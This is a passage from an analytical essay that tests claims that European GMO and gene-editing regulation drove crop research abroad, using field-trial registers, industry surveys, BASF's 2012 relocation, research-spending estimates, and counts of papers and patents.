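| 2007 | 111 | about 330–420 | 932 | 36–45% |

The 2007 figure is a range because some Spanish programs list several years but still have to file annually. With the listed durations, the average had risen to 3.8 years, but it drops to about three if each Spanish notification counts as one year.

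At its peak, Europe had about a quarter as many trials as the United States on the raw counts but more than half as many on the adjusted counts, so it started from a much stronger position than people usually suppose. The conversion does not change the 76% fall, because it multiplies both years by the same number. The conversion would be misleading if notifications in 1998 were typically longer or shorter than those in 2001, and the published averages are not broken down by year.

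Trial-years also don't account for the number of sites, so the adjustment probably makes Europe compare better with the United States than it should. In fiscal year 2012, American regulators authorized 9,133 sites under 767 releases, according to Global Farmer Network's *Biotech crops in the United States*. That is about 12 sites per release, twice the European average for 2002–2007. But Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues report that American site numbers had risen very rapidly since 2005, so the ratio in 1998 may have been quite different.

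Published comparisons often make the simpler mistake of comparing different periods. Green and colleagues compare "over 730" European consents in 2002–2009 with 16,049 American records, a ratio of 22 to 1, but the American figure starts with the first trial in the 1980s. For the same eight years, the yearly American figures add up to 7,274, a ratio of 10 to 1. Converting the European consents to trial-years reduces it to about 3 to 1. The gap is still large, but most of the original ratio came from the choice of dates and units.

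The European Commission's review uses the same period, 2002–2007, for all three places, and lists more than 6,800 trials in the United States, 1,400 in Canada and 420 in the EU. But its American total is about a fifth higher than the sum of the yearly figures in Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues, and some of the Canadian trials involved plants that are not GMOs.

The same scale allows a crude test of relocation. Between 1998 and 2001, the number of trial-years that Europe authorized annually fell by about 500. If all of that work had moved to the United States, American releases should have risen by nearly half, but they rose by only 12 releases. They reached a record of 1,194 in 2002, then dropped to 813 the next year. A smaller shift could have gone undetected, because American companies may have cut some of their own trials at the same time, or because a European company could add sites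 to an American permit without adding a release. The work could also have gone to Argentina or China. Still, the registers show no sign of a wholesale transfer of European trials to the United States, which would have been visible.

### Trials since 2022

Ricroch and colleagues tried to count every trial in the world in 2022 and 2023. They combined official databases with a survey of researchers in 55 countries and found 187 trials in 30 countries. Public bodies ran about two-thirds of them. Europe, including Britain, Switzerland and Iceland, had 31.

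The world total is far too low, which makes Europe's share, about a sixth, look healthier than it is. The United States alone approved 665 releases in 2012. Ricroch and colleagues found no complete American database, and they counted a multi-year trial only once, in the year it began. Plants that a country has exempted from its GMO rules also often appear in no register. The survey is more useful for showing which countries have trials than how many each has.

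Only 23 of the 187 trials involved gene-edited plants. According to the survey, 13 of these were in Europe (Belgium, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom). European researchers have to register edited plants that an American developer may be able to plant without telling anyone, so these figures are not evidence that Europe leads in such trials.

Field trials of gene-edited plants have since increased quickly. Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, counted about 100 in the EU and the United Kingdom by March 2026 (*Field trials of NGT plants*, 2026). This total is cumulative, starting with a trial of poplar approved in 2016.

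The total was about 50 in August 2024, according to Ricroch and colleagues, so it doubled in 19 months. Ohne Gentechnik's *More field trials with plants from New Genetic Engineering in Europe* listed an earlier breakdown of 35 trials in the EU and 18 in the United Kingdom, where researchers no longer need formal approval for many edited plants. New trials of transgenic plants in the EU remain very rare.

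Researchers in the EU started more of these trials as lighter marketing rules came closer, although they still needed the full trial permit. Ricroch and colleagues also found that every recent EU trial of an edited plant involved the kind of small change that the proposed law would treat like conventional breeding. They suggest that laboratories may be avoiding plants that would be hard to sell, which fits the market explanation for the first collapse. Alternatively, they suggest that researchers still prefer older methods for larger changes to the genome.

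### Looking for the missing trials

A gap in the European register can have reasons other than relocation, cancellation and redirection. Some developers had finished testing and needed no more trials. Some breeders never planned a trial because they saw no market and chose a different project years earlier. A count of European trials does not distinguish between any of these reasons.

Lheureux and Menrad predicted that large companies would "continue relocating their research" and trials, but they measured only European notifications. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*, a 2003 text on the Commission study behind their article, states as fact that large companies had already moved research and trials out of the EU. To test that claim with registers, one would have to check whether trials of the same crop and trait, preferably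 by the same applicant, appeared abroad as they disappeared from Europe.

Sugar beet offers some evidence that companies moved trials out of Europe. European notifications for the crop peaked at 52 a year, then totalled about five under the new directive up to 2007. In the United States, one of the main applicants for modified beet was Betaseed, a subsidiary of the German seed company KWS, so a European company was testing in America a crop that had almost disappeared from European trials. But all applicants together ran only 28 American beet trials in 2002–2007, and Canada had another 18. Even if all of these had come from Europe, they would replace only a small part of what Europe lost.

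The pattern is different for plants that make medicines. They accounted for 11% of European laboratory projects in the Commission's 2003 study but only 16 field-trial notifications in ten years. American regulators issued 198 permits and acknowledgments for such plants between 1991 and mid-2002, covering 315 trials, most of them after 1998. The timing is consistent with a move from Europe, but also with an American industry growing by itself while European projects were still too young for field trials. Lheureux and Menrad compare the totals without tracing the applicants.

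A rise in trials abroad can have a purely local cause. *Field trials of GM trees in the USA* records a fivefold increase in American trials of modified trees from the 1990s to the 2000s, when European trials were in trouble. But a single American company, ArborGen, was running 36 of the 40 company trials then active. American applications for modified apples showed no similar jump. *Recent Developments and Strategies for the Application of Agrobacterium-Mediated Transformation of Apple* found 31 in 1991–2000, 30 in the next decade and 40 in the one after.

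Company totals are weak evidence that research moved out of Europe. According to Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues, the Swiss company Syngenta had 565 of the more than 17,000 American releases by September 2013. That confirms that a European company tested crops in the United States on a large scale, but the total goes back to 1985 and includes work for American farmers that Syngenta would have done there anyway.

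The most direct evidence of movement concerns France, where the last trial took place in 2013. Ricroch and colleagues say that French researchers and companies have had to take trials to the United Kingdom or Argentina, but do not say how many. They also searched published research and found no general trend of European laboratories moving trials to more permissive countries. They conclude that most laboratories either ran no trials or had not yet published them. The search covered only 33 articles on gene-edited plants, and companies publish few of their trials, so its findings apply more to public laboratories than to seed firms.

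## What firms and laboratories said in surveys

Trial counts cannot show why a developer stopped, so researchers have also asked developers directly. The European Commission surveyed them in 2002, during the moratorium, and the seed industry did so in 2020, after the Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants are regulated GMOs. Most of the percentages quoted about Europe's lost crop research come from these two surveys.

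### The Commission's survey of 2002

The Commission's Joint Research Centre conducted a survey with the University of Hohenheim and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research. According to the Commission's press release, carried by Times Higher Education, they used questionnaires and personal interviews between February and April 2002. They approached "all major biotech players in Europe", including universities, public research centers, and large and small companies. The release gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate, so readers cannot tell whether organizations that had lost projects were more likely to reply.

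Of all respondents, 39% had cancelled GMO research projects in the previous four years, and among private companies the share was 61%. Carrell (2003), in *mass exodus of Europe's biotech companies from GM crops*, reports cancellations by 68% of large companies, 25% of university institutes and 22% of other research institutes. Since the share for all companies was 61%, small companies must have reported cancellations less often than large ones. Some newspapers misreported the figures. The NZ Herald, for example, gave 39% as the share for institutes and universities, which made cancellations in the public sector look much more common than they were.

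The gap between companies and public institutes could arise largely because big companies run more projects. The percentages count organizations that cancelled at least one project. If every project had a one-in-five chance of ending early within four years, a laboratory with one project would have a 20% chance of reporting a cancellation, and a company with five would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). These figures are close to the survey's 22% and 68%. The press release also gives no comparable figure for American companies, or for Europe before 1998, and companies drop research projects in ordinary years too. The trial register is better evidence that companies pulled back further than institutes, because company notifications fell much more steeply.

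Respondents blamed the unclear legal situation most often, followed by low public acceptance and an uncertain market. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% named the law as their main reason. That is more than half of those who had cancelled something if the figure is a share of all respondents, but fewer than one respondent in ten if it is a share of only those who had cancelled.

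Much of the legal uncertainty that respondents complained about came from the moratorium, so even this complaint was largely about whether a crop could ever go on sale. They were also objecting to unclear law rather than strict law. Companies waiting for rules may return once they know them, and the European Commission's review of the trial register shows that large companies did.

Universities and public institutes gave different reasons. According to Mitchell's article, which GMWatch reposted, they tended to cite a lack of funding and doubts about whether the science would work. Mitchell suggests that political hostility had affected research grants. Joyce Tait, the Edinburgh researcher, similarly thought that the Commission's own funding program offered little encouragement for the science because the European Parliament had to pass any proposal. But the doubts about the science may have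 been justified. Companies were using much the same methods, so some of their projects probably failed too, and some companies probably blamed the law for projects that they would have dropped anyway.

### From cancelled projects to departed companies

The published results count cancelled projects without following them, so the 61% mixes relocation, redirection and outright cancellation in unknown proportions.

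The Commission's press release nevertheless presented relocation as a fact. Klaus Menrad, who helped write the study, said more cautiously in Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003) that relocation would become more likely the longer the moratorium lasted. Bionity's *Dramatic fall in EU genetically modified organism research, says report*, an article built around comments from the industry association EuropaBio, says the study showed that product development was being displaced to other countries.

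Tait said that early-stage research was beginning to move overseas. She had good reason to know, but she gave no numbers. Reports suggest that small companies changed their methods instead of relocating. According to the NZ Herald, they had gone back to conventional breeding, which did not require the same tests.

### Seed companies after the 2018 ruling

The second survey came from Euroseeds, the trade association of European seed companies. The Commission had asked associations for data for a study of the ruling's consequences, which national governments had requested, and Euroseeds surveyed its members between January and May 2020. *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* (Jorasch, 2020) reports the answers of 62 companies. Thirty-three were direct members of Euroseeds, whose response rate was above 90%. The other 29 came through national seed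 associations, and Jorasch gives no response rate for them.

Euroseeds classed companies with yearly turnover above €450 million as large and those with turnover below €50 million as small. Large companies made up 10% of the sample, or about six. The counts below are the published percentages multiplied by the size of each group.

| Effect of the 2018 ruling on gene-editing work | Large companies (about 6) | Small and medium companies (about 56) |
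|---|---|---|
| Stopped or reduced it | 33% (about 2) | about 40% (about 22) |
| Turned product development to non-EU markets | 100% (about 6) | about 20% (about 11) |
| Kept it at the same level, at least for some projects | no figure in the text | about 50% (about 28) |

Companies could choose more than one answer, because a ruling can end one project without affecting another. At least two of the large companies must therefore have cut some work and redirected other work. Euroseeds' reply to the European Commission, which the Commission published as *Stakeholder questionnaire on new genomic techniques* (2020), gives lower figures from the same 62 companies. It reports that around 30% of small and medium companies and 20% of large ones had stopped or reduced their work. There were so few large companies that the difference between 20% and 33% is about one firm.

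The answer that every large company gave appears to describe redirection, since it concerns the market a product is for. But Jorasch also argues that the ruling did more harm than the number of companies suggests, because those that "moved activities outside the EU" were mainly big companies with big research budgets. This claim is about location, and it has some support in the written comments, where a number of companies said that they worked on gene editing only outside the EU or only for markets outside it. Jorasch does not separate these two groups and gives no figures for spending or staff.

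Companies' public statements after the ruling show the same mixture of redirection and relocation. European Biotechnology's *CJEU ruling triggers exodus of EU plant research* reports that the German seed company KWS would redirect its development of gene-edited crops towards markets outside the EU. The largest trader in seed potatoes, a Dutch company, announced that it would relocate its CRISPR research. Both were statements of intent made within months of the ruling. In a survey of Dutch plant breeders by Wageningen researchers, which Jorasch cites as confirmation, companies with major markets outside the EU likewise said they intended to move research there.

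### Why gene discovery continued

Half of the smaller companies kept at least some gene-editing work at its old level, partly because much of it never leads to a gene-edited product. In gene discovery, a researcher uses CRISPR to switch off one gene in a laboratory plant and sees what changes. If the plant becomes resistant to mildew, for example, the breeder learns that the gene affects resistance. The breeder can then look for a natural variant of that gene in existing varieties and bring it into a crop by ordinary crossing. The laboratory plant is a regulated GMO, but the variety sold to farmers needs no GMO approval.

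According to European Biotechnology, the Dutch vegetable breeder Rijk Zwaan would not use CRISPR to develop varieties but continued to use it in research. One company in the Euroseeds survey wrote that it now used the technology only to discover and validate genes, and had stopped developing products with partners. Some small and medium-sized companies continued the work mainly to be ready if the law changed.

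These answers fit the economic prediction that a rule on sales will affect product development more than laboratory research, especially when the laboratory rules are fairly light. But the two are not fully separate, because breeders often need to see how a gene behaves in a field. Companies said the shortage of European capacity for GMO trials hindered gene discovery too. Euroseeds told the Commission that trials had become so rare that many national authorities no longer knew how to handle an application promptly.

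More than 60% of the companies active in gene editing were still using it to develop products in 2020, although some had explicitly ruled out the EU market. Between 33% and 45%, depending on company size, said European rules had delayed a planned launch.

### Public laboratories and the Commission's 2021 study

Evidence from public laboratories is more limited. After the ruling, the Wissenschaftlerkreis Grüne Gentechnik, a German platform that supports agricultural biotechnology, surveyed 197 plant researchers across the EU. European Biotechnology reports that nearly 74% expected the ruling to reduce public and private funding for new breeding methods, though this is a forecast rather than a measure of lost funding. Many were unwilling to run field trials of edited plants under the GMO label because they feared that activists would destroy the trials. Both the public register of trial sites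 and public hostility contribute to this reluctance.

In the same survey, only 53% of the researchers wanted the law changed, probably fewer than the organizers had hoped. A further 25% opposed a change because they feared it would lead to another twenty-year blockage.

The European Commission's *Study on the status of new genomic techniques under Union law* (2021) is the most official source on the effects of the ruling, and people often cite it to confirm the industry's account. It states that there have been "reports of negative impacts" on public and private research, and that most development takes place outside the EU. Instead of surveying laboratories, the Commission sent online questionnaires to national governments and to EU-level associations, which answered on behalf of their members. Euroseeds ran its survey to fill in one of these questionnaires, so citing both the study and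 the survey partly counts the same companies twice.

The governments' replies are more independent, since national authorities handle the trial applications. Some governments reported that applicants had withdrawn or cancelled field trials after the ruling because of the paperwork and cost. This is direct evidence of an effect on research, though the study does not give the number of trials affected.

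Opponents of deregulation rejected the study's conclusions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Biased from the outset* (2021), a joint response by campaign groups and by farming and business associations, accuses the Commission of failing to uphold environmental and consumer protection. A later European Commission questionnaire (2022) asked selected experts and stakeholders 97 questions about the likely effects of different policies in 2030–2035, so it could collect informed guesses but not a record of what laboratories had done.

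### Interested witnesses

The companies in the Euroseeds survey had an interest in reporting harm, because Euroseeds was collecting their answers for a Commission study that could lead to a change in the law. Euroseeds kept the individual replies confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. Jorasch, who was the association's manager for "Plant Breeding Innovation Advocacy", discloses the employment and says that no company influenced the analysis, but the companies' own incentive could still have affected their answers.

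This bias makes some answers easier to believe than others, because a lobby for deregulation gains nothing by reporting that half of the smaller companies carried on as before, or that the ruling had little effect on gene discovery. Small and medium companies also named patents and a lack of expertise as obstacles, and looser GMO rules would remove neither. The answers about future investment are weaker evidence, because they didn't commit the companies to spending anything. All the large companies, 86% of the medium ones and nearly 70% of the small ones said they would invest, or invest more, in gene editing if the EU treated the plants as conventional varieties.

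Memory is a bigger problem for the 2002 survey, which asked people to look back over four years. Someone explaining in 2002 why a project had ended in 1999 could easily blame the moratorium, even if it wasn't the cause. The Euroseeds questionnaire asked directly what had changed since the ruling, which could also lead respondents to attribute unrelated changes to it. Neither survey had a comparison group of seed companies without European customers, which would have helped with this problem.

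A company that had closed, or had already moved all its crop research out of Europe, was less likely to receive a questionnaire. The surveys could therefore exaggerate how many projects European rules ended and still miss some of the companies that left.

### Large firms and small firms

Large companies in the Euroseeds survey did as much gene-editing research outside the EU as inside it, while small and medium companies did most of theirs in Europe. This difference is easier to trust than any of the percentages because it depends less on opinion, and companies have little reason to misreport where their laboratories are. A company that already has a site abroad, for example in Iowa, can move a project there without building anything.

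Small companies also rely more on partnerships with public institutes, which are hard to take abroad, and most of these companies sell mainly in Europe. Euroseeds told the Commission that breeders who work on both regulated GMOs and conventional varieties have to keep them apart, with separate greenhouses, laboratories and trial land. Large companies that stay in Europe can afford this, but small ones tend to avoid regulated plants entirely.

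The trial register, which does not depend on what companies chose to disclose, shows a similar split. Small and medium companies made only 6% of notifications in 1991–2001, and their share shrank further after 2002, while large companies resumed trials on a large scale. Lheureux and Menrad had warned that small companies which had scaled down would probably not re-enter the field, and up to 2007 they were right. They had also expected large companies to keep taking their trials elsewhere, but that did not happen, at least in those years.

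Company size partly reflects whether a firm has customers and sites in other countries. About eleven of the small and medium companies turned to markets outside the EU, and 98% of the companies active in gene editing had some research, production or sales abroad. But selling some seed in Ukraine or Turkey is evidently not enough to let a small breeder move its research program there.

Sometimes moving would not help. European Biotechnology describes a Belgian spin-out that was using gene editing to protect African bananas from two fungal diseases. After the ruling, it lost €1 million in venture capital and a commercial partner. The farmers involved export most of their bananas to Europe, so the fruit would have needed GMO approval there, at an extra cost of at least €20 million.

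Jorasch expects large companies to keep their advantage over small ones even after the rules are lifted. Large companies can keep developing gene-edited crops abroad and bring them to Europe once the law allows it, while small ones will have to catch up. If that is right, strict rules will have helped large companies, which were best able to avoid them.

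## What company records, spending, papers and patents show

The surveys did not follow individual projects, but company records make this possible for at least one firm. In January 2012 BASF, the developer of the Amflora potato, announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology subsidiary, BASF Plant Science, from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. The move became a standard example of Europe losing its GMO research, though relocation was only part of what BASF did.

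### BASF's 2012 decision

News reports made BASF's move sound complete. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported that the company would move its biotechnology research to the United States, but didn't mention that two European research centers would stay open. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that all of BASF's development of modified plants was going to the United States, but added that some jobs would go to Berlin and Belgium. Both reported a loss of about 140 jobs.

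The 140 jobs were a net reduction in Europe, and fewer than half of them went abroad. BASF's announcement, which PotatoPro's *BASF stops development of GM Potatoes* (2012) reproduces almost in full, listed 157 staff in Limburgerhof and 57 in Gatersleben, both in Germany, and six in Svalöv, Sweden. BASF planned to keep 11 posts in Limburgerhof, transfer 123 to other sites ("mainly Raleigh") and cut 78. If all 78 cuts were in Europe, the other 62 of the 140 jobs must have moved abroad, and the remaining 61 transfers must have been between European sites.

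BASF's figures account for only 212 of the 220 employees at the three sites. If the other eight jobs also disappeared from Europe, only 54 moved abroad. The subsidiary had about 840 employees worldwide, according to the full text of the announcement in GM Watch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), so roughly 7% of its jobs left Europe. BASF did not say how many of these were in research and how many in management.

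BASF also stopped developing every crop it had meant only for European farmers. These were five potatoes and a wheat that resisted a fungal disease. Three of the potatoes (Amflora, Amadea and Modena) had altered starch, Fortuna resisted the disease late blight, and the fifth was a starch potato with the same resistance. BASF ended its own work on these crops instead of moving it to Raleigh.

BASF planned to expand its research in Ghent and Berlin. Peter Eckes, the president of BASF Plant Science, called conditions for growing modified crops in Europe unfavorable but praised the universities and research institutes in both cities. The company wanted its scientists there to keep looking for useful genes, mainly for crops such as maize, soybeans and rice.

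| Part of the decision | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and other posts moved abroad | about 54–62 posts | Relocation |
| Crops meant only for European farmers | five potatoes and one wheat | Cancellation |
| Posts cut | 78 | Mostly cancellation |
| Posts moved to other European sites | about 61–69 | Redirection |
| Gene discovery in Ghent and Berlin | BASF planned to strengthen it | Redirection |

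"Redirection" fits the last two rows only loosely, because much of BASF's plant research was for farmers in the Americas well before 2012. In 2009 Brazil approved a soybean that BASF had developed with Embrapa, the country's agricultural research agency. A drought-tolerant maize from BASF's partnership with Monsanto won US approval in 2011. BASF Plant Science had also had a site in Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh, since 1998, according to BASF (2012). A month after the move, the company announced a $33 million investment in its research facilities there, but this was partly for insecticide research, so the figure does not measure how much research moved from Germany.

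After the move, BASF kept some staff in Limburgerhof to deal with European regulators, because its crops for the Americas still needed EU import approval.

### Did the rules cause it?

BASF mainly blamed a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians", in the words of Stefan Marcinowski, the board member responsible for plant biotechnology. He said it made no business sense to keep investing in products that only European farmers would grow. Eckes also blamed the "regulatory conditions", in a statement that ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) quotes. A few years later, BASF said its headquarters was in Raleigh to be close to the main markets in North and South America.

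Amflora helps to separate these reasons, because BASF dropped the potato in 2012, after it had been approved. European farmers could legally grow it, so the lack of a permit cannot have been the immediate cause. But approval had taken 13 years, and the wait may have contributed by using up years in which the potato could have earned money and by showing BASF what to expect for the next one. DW also reports that opposition in Germany was so strong that BASF had to keep its test sites under constant guard.

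The case against the rules is stronger for the potatoes that had not yet been approved. BASF at first continued their applications to keep its options open. A year later it gave up on Fortuna, Amadea and Modena, citing an uncertain regulatory environment and threats to destroy its fields (BASF, 2013). A lighter law would have helped with the uncertainty but not with the threats.

### What happened to the research afterwards

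In the same January 2013 announcement, BASF said it was starting a project on fungus-resistant maize in North Carolina. The project would build on soybean work in Limburgerhof, where BASF was evidently still doing research. The German work was redirection, since soybean is grown mainly in the Americas. But the new maize jobs went to the United States, and a count of the posts that left Germany in 2012 does not include this kind of loss.

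BASF cancelled American research at the same time. It ended a project on more nutritious maize, closed six field sites in the Midwest and cut about 40 jobs. American farmers were already growing modified maize on a large scale, so a hostile market does not explain this decision. Some of the cancelled European projects might also have ended under friendlier rules.

In 2016, BASF made a much larger cut, eliminating about 350 of its 700 jobs in plant biotechnology research and development, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America (BASF, 2016). Europe lost more jobs in this cut than in 2012. BASF said it was ending projects with "extremely high technical challenges" that would need a lot more time and money, and this time it did not mention European politics.

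The 2016 figures also show that at least 180 of the 700 jobs were still in Europe four years after BASF had supposedly left. BASF kept smaller research sites in Ghent, Berlin and Limburgerhof. The projects it ended included the maize project started in North Carolina in 2013, while fungus-resistant soybeans remained a priority.

European rules may have indirectly affected the 2016 cuts, because a company that could sell a new trait in Europe as well as in the Americas would have had more revenue to justify a difficult project. But BASF also ended work on rice, which few European farmers grow, and made cuts on both continents.

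### Other large companies

Bayer, the other big German developer, stayed in Europe. Laursen's *BASF moves GM crop research to US* reports that Bayer's crop division had no plans to leave in 2012 and was keeping an active research program in Ghent. Bayer's British spokesman, Julian Little, called Europe "an excellent place to do research" but said that selling the technology there remained difficult. The economic theory predicts this outcome for gene discovery when the main obstacle is a rule on sales.

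In 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, a leading GMO seed business. Inf'OGM's *Crispr cas9 access to a minefield* notes that the Chinese state company ChemChina bought Syngenta, which was Swiss-owned. Classifying research by the parent company's nationality would show one huge program moving to Germany and another moving from Switzerland to China, even if no scientist had moved. Syngenta's many American field trials, which began long before the sale, better indicate where it tested its crops, but they don't show where it made its discoveries.

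In 2013 Monsanto withdrew its pending applications to grow new genetically modified crops in the EU because they had almost no chance of approval. It continued to seek approval for imports, which it usually won. The withdrawal removed possible crops from European fields but did not move the company's main research, which was already in the United States.

A subsidiary of the German seed company KWS had tested modified sugar beet in the United States, and KWS was still one of BASF's biotechnology partners in 2013. Its stated plans after the 2018 court ruling also concerned products for other markets, so KWS seems to have redirected its research more than relocated it.

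Some writers treat these announcements as departures. In *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security*, Smyth, McHughen and colleagues (2021) write that BASF and Bayer announced immediately after the ruling that they were relocating their gene-editing research outside the EU, but they do not say how many jobs or projects moved. The coverage of BASF in 2012 is a reason to look for those numbers before counting the announcements as relocation.

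Other European developers were still active. Limagrain, a French seed company, is one of the main holders of patents on CRISPR-edited plants outside China, according to *CRISPR Technology 2025* (Modder and Palazzoli, 2025), a report for the Swiss patent office. *Mapping CRISPR-Cas9 public and commercial innovation using The Lens institutional toolkit* (Jefferson, Lang and colleagues, 2021) found that BASF and Syngenta were among the first seed companies to license CRISPR. BASF also agreed in 2017 and 2018 to buy Bayer's vegetable seed business, so it was expanding in seeds soon after halving its biotechnology staff.

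Smaller firms could also work in Europe for customers elsewhere. *Genome-Editing Products Line up for the Market* (Polidoros, Nianiou-Obeidat and colleagues, 2024) reports that the British company Tropic Biosciences edited a banana to brown more slowly, and that the Philippines decided in 2023 that the banana was not a GMO. This resembles redirection, but a banana developer would probably seek customers in the tropics under any European law.

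### The fall from 33.3% to 7.7%

A widely repeated figure suggests that research left Europe on a much larger scale. Smyth and colleagues write that Europe's share of the world's agricultural research investment fell from a third in the mid-1990s to less than 10% by 2013. They conclude that European regulation drove billions of euros of investment elsewhere.

Their source, Phillips McDougall's *R&D trends for chemical crop protection products* (2013), is a consultancy study for the trade association of European pesticide makers. It estimated the share of crop-protection research that went into products *for the European market*, so the figure cannot show where companies did their research. A herbicide that BASF scientists in Germany invented for Brazilian soybeans would count as research for the rest of the world, while a fungicide that an American laboratory developed for French wheat would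 count towards Europe.

Smyth and colleagues also applied a figure for crop protection research to all agricultural research and changed the starting date. The share was 33.3% in the 1980s and had already fallen to 25.0% in the 1990s.

The 7.7% figure can mislead even as a measure of markets. The table below gives the numbers behind it. The ingredients are the active chemicals in pesticides, and the last column includes some that were still in development.

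| | 1980s | 1990s | 2005–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pesticide ingredients worldwide | 123 | 128 | 73 |
| Ingredients aimed mainly at Europe | 41 (33.3%) | 40 (31.3%) | 12 (16.4%) |
| Spending on chemical research | $1,271 million | $2,450 million | $3,163 million |
| Part assigned to Europe | $424 million | $766 million | $520 million |
| Spending including GMO traits | $1,271 million | $3,060 million | $6,711 million |
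| Europe's share of that total | 33.3% | 25.0% | 7.7% |

The European spending figures appear to be calculated from the number of ingredients, not from company budgets. For the last period, 12 of the 73 ingredients were mainly for Europe, and 12/73 of $3,163 million is $520 million. The same calculation reproduces the two earlier figures. This method treats every ingredient as equally expensive and assigns each one to a single region. Azoxystrobin, for example, counts as a global product and adds nothing to Europe's share, although Phillips McDougall lists it among the major fungicides for cereals in Poland and the Czech Republic.

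The study then divides the European amount by a total that includes research on GMO traits, and assigns none of the GMO spending to Europe. That spending rose from about $610 million in 1995 to about $3.5 billion in 2012. So Europe's share would have dropped even if companies had not touched their pesticide research for Europe. Without the GMO spending, the share fell from 33.3% to 16.4%, or by half. (The study prints "a decline of 70.7%" next to these two percentages, but this is the drop in the number of ingredients, from 41 to 12.)

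The annual research spending assigned to Europe was higher in 2012 than in the 1980s, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. It fell by about a third, or $246 million, between 1995 and 2012. The 1980s figure is an estimate, because Phillips McDougall assumed that companies spent the same share of their sales on research in 1985 as in 1995.

Phillips McDougall blames both the rejection of GMOs and a "harsh regulatory environment" for the decline. However, the harsh rules in question are mainly those on pesticides. Since 2011 the EU has refused some chemicals because of what they could do at any dose, even if farmers and consumers would be exposed to very little. The study also lists commercial causes:

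- The pesticide market in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004 was mature. It grew by 1.5% a year in dollars over the five years to 2012, compared with 13.2% in Latin America and 9.8% in Asia.
- Companies were developing chemicals to use alongside modified seed, which farmers plant mostly in the Americas.
- Mergers had roughly halved the number of companies looking for new pesticides, and those that remained were spending more on defending old products whose patents had run out.

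The study supports a narrower claim than Smyth and colleagues make. Companies were designing fewer new pesticides for European farmers and spending their fast-growing GMO budgets on crops for other continents, but European laboratories may have done much of that work.

### Papers on gene-edited crops

Scientific papers are a better guide to where research happens, because they list their authors' laboratory addresses. Papers mostly reflect work at universities and public institutes, since companies publish less. Three reviews have counted papers on CRISPR-edited crops by country.

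*Use of CRISPR systems in plant genome editing* (Ricroch, Clairand and Harwood, 2017) found 52 papers from 2014 to mid-2017 with a practical use in farming. A review by Polidoros and colleagues covers 837 studies in a public database of edited crops. *Use of CRISPR Technology in Gene Editing for Tolerance to Biotic Factors* (Mascarenhas, Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) looked only at resistance to pests and diseases and found 296 papers.

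| Review | Papers | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricroch and colleagues | 52 | 42% | 19% | 17% |
| Polidoros and colleagues | 837 | 45.3% | 10.4% (North America) | 8.6% |
| Mascarenhas and colleagues | 296 | 53.4% | 10.1% | at least 7.8% |

The percentages in the last row differ from the published ones. Mascarenhas and colleagues report 59.8% for China and 11.4% for the United States, but their counts are 158 and 30 out of 296. The published percentages fit a total of about 264, so the researchers may have left out papers they could not assign to a country. They give no total for Europe. Germany had 12 papers, Spain four, the Netherlands three, and Sweden and the United Kingdom two each, for a total of 23 before adding countries with a single paper.

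The second review also understates Europe's share, because Polidoros and colleagues put collaborations between continents in a separate group, which makes up 18.7% of the studies. Among the studies from a single continent, Europe's share is 10.6% and North America's is 12.8%.

Europe's share of the papers halved between the first review and the second, and the American share fell by almost half. The 2018 court ruling in Europe came between the two reviews, but the United States had chosen not to regulate many edited plants as GMOs. China and other Asian countries were publishing much more, which reduced everyone else's share. The first review was also very small, with only nine European papers, so one more would have raised Europe's share by about two percentage points.

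Comparing Europe with North America, where the rules were much lighter, gives a rough idea of how much Europe's rules could explain. Europe would have needed about 15 more papers out of 837 to match North America's 10.4%, and about 300 more to match China. North America was nearly as far behind China as Europe was, so most of Europe's gap with China must have other causes. The rules could have cost Europe more than 15 papers, since it might have overtaken North America under lighter ones, but these counts show no drop like the collapse in European field trials.

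Another cause is rice. More than a third of the papers that Mascarenhas and colleagues reviewed were about rice, which European scientists had less reason to study, and Ricroch, Clairand and Harwood found that most of the rice research came from China. They also suggest that uncertain European rules may have held back work with a commercial aim. This is plausible, but they had no earlier period or other field for comparison.

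These papers contain little sign that public laboratories in Europe redirected their work to crops for the Americas, such as soybeans. Legumes, the group that includes soybeans, made up only 1.4% of European studies, compared with 7.0% worldwide. The main subjects were vegetables and cereals. Seed companies seem to have redirected their work, while public scientists kept working on crops that Europeans grow, even if those crops had little chance of reaching a field. Polidoros and colleagues write that gene editing in the EU is mainly a research tool and that the results often do not reach a greenhouse.

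### Patents, and the comparison with medicine

Europe looks much weaker in patents than in papers. *Worldwide CRISPR patent landscape shows strong geographical biases* (Martin-Laffon, Kuntz and Ricroch, 2019) covers patents on CRISPR gene editing in every field, from medicine to farming. It counts patent families, which group all the applications for one invention across countries. A summary of the study (Ricroch, Martin-Laffon and Kuntz, 2019) reports 2,072 families, including 872 from the United States and 858 from China. The remaining 342, or 16.5%, came from all other countries, including Japan, South Korea and the whole of Europe.

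By 2025 the number of patent families had passed 23,000. Modder and Palazzoli report that 51% of first applications came from China and 36% from the United States, which leaves at most 13% for the rest of the world.

China's lead partly reflects how its institutes use patents. Only 8.3% of the Chinese inventions had applications in other countries, which cost more and suggest that the owner expects to earn money there. Excluding the Chinese inventions without foreign applications raises the share of countries other than China and the United States to as much as 24% of the total. This is harsher on China, because other countries' purely domestic patents are still counted, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the method.

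Maize is an extreme case. *Analysis of the Utilization and Prospects of CRISPR-Cas Technology*, a review of patents up to March 2022, found 123 distinct inventions that used CRISPR in maize, of which Chinese institutes had filed 104 (84.55%). Europe and the United States, which is home to some of the world's largest maize seed companies, together accounted for at most 19. Few people would conclude that American regulation had driven maize research to China.

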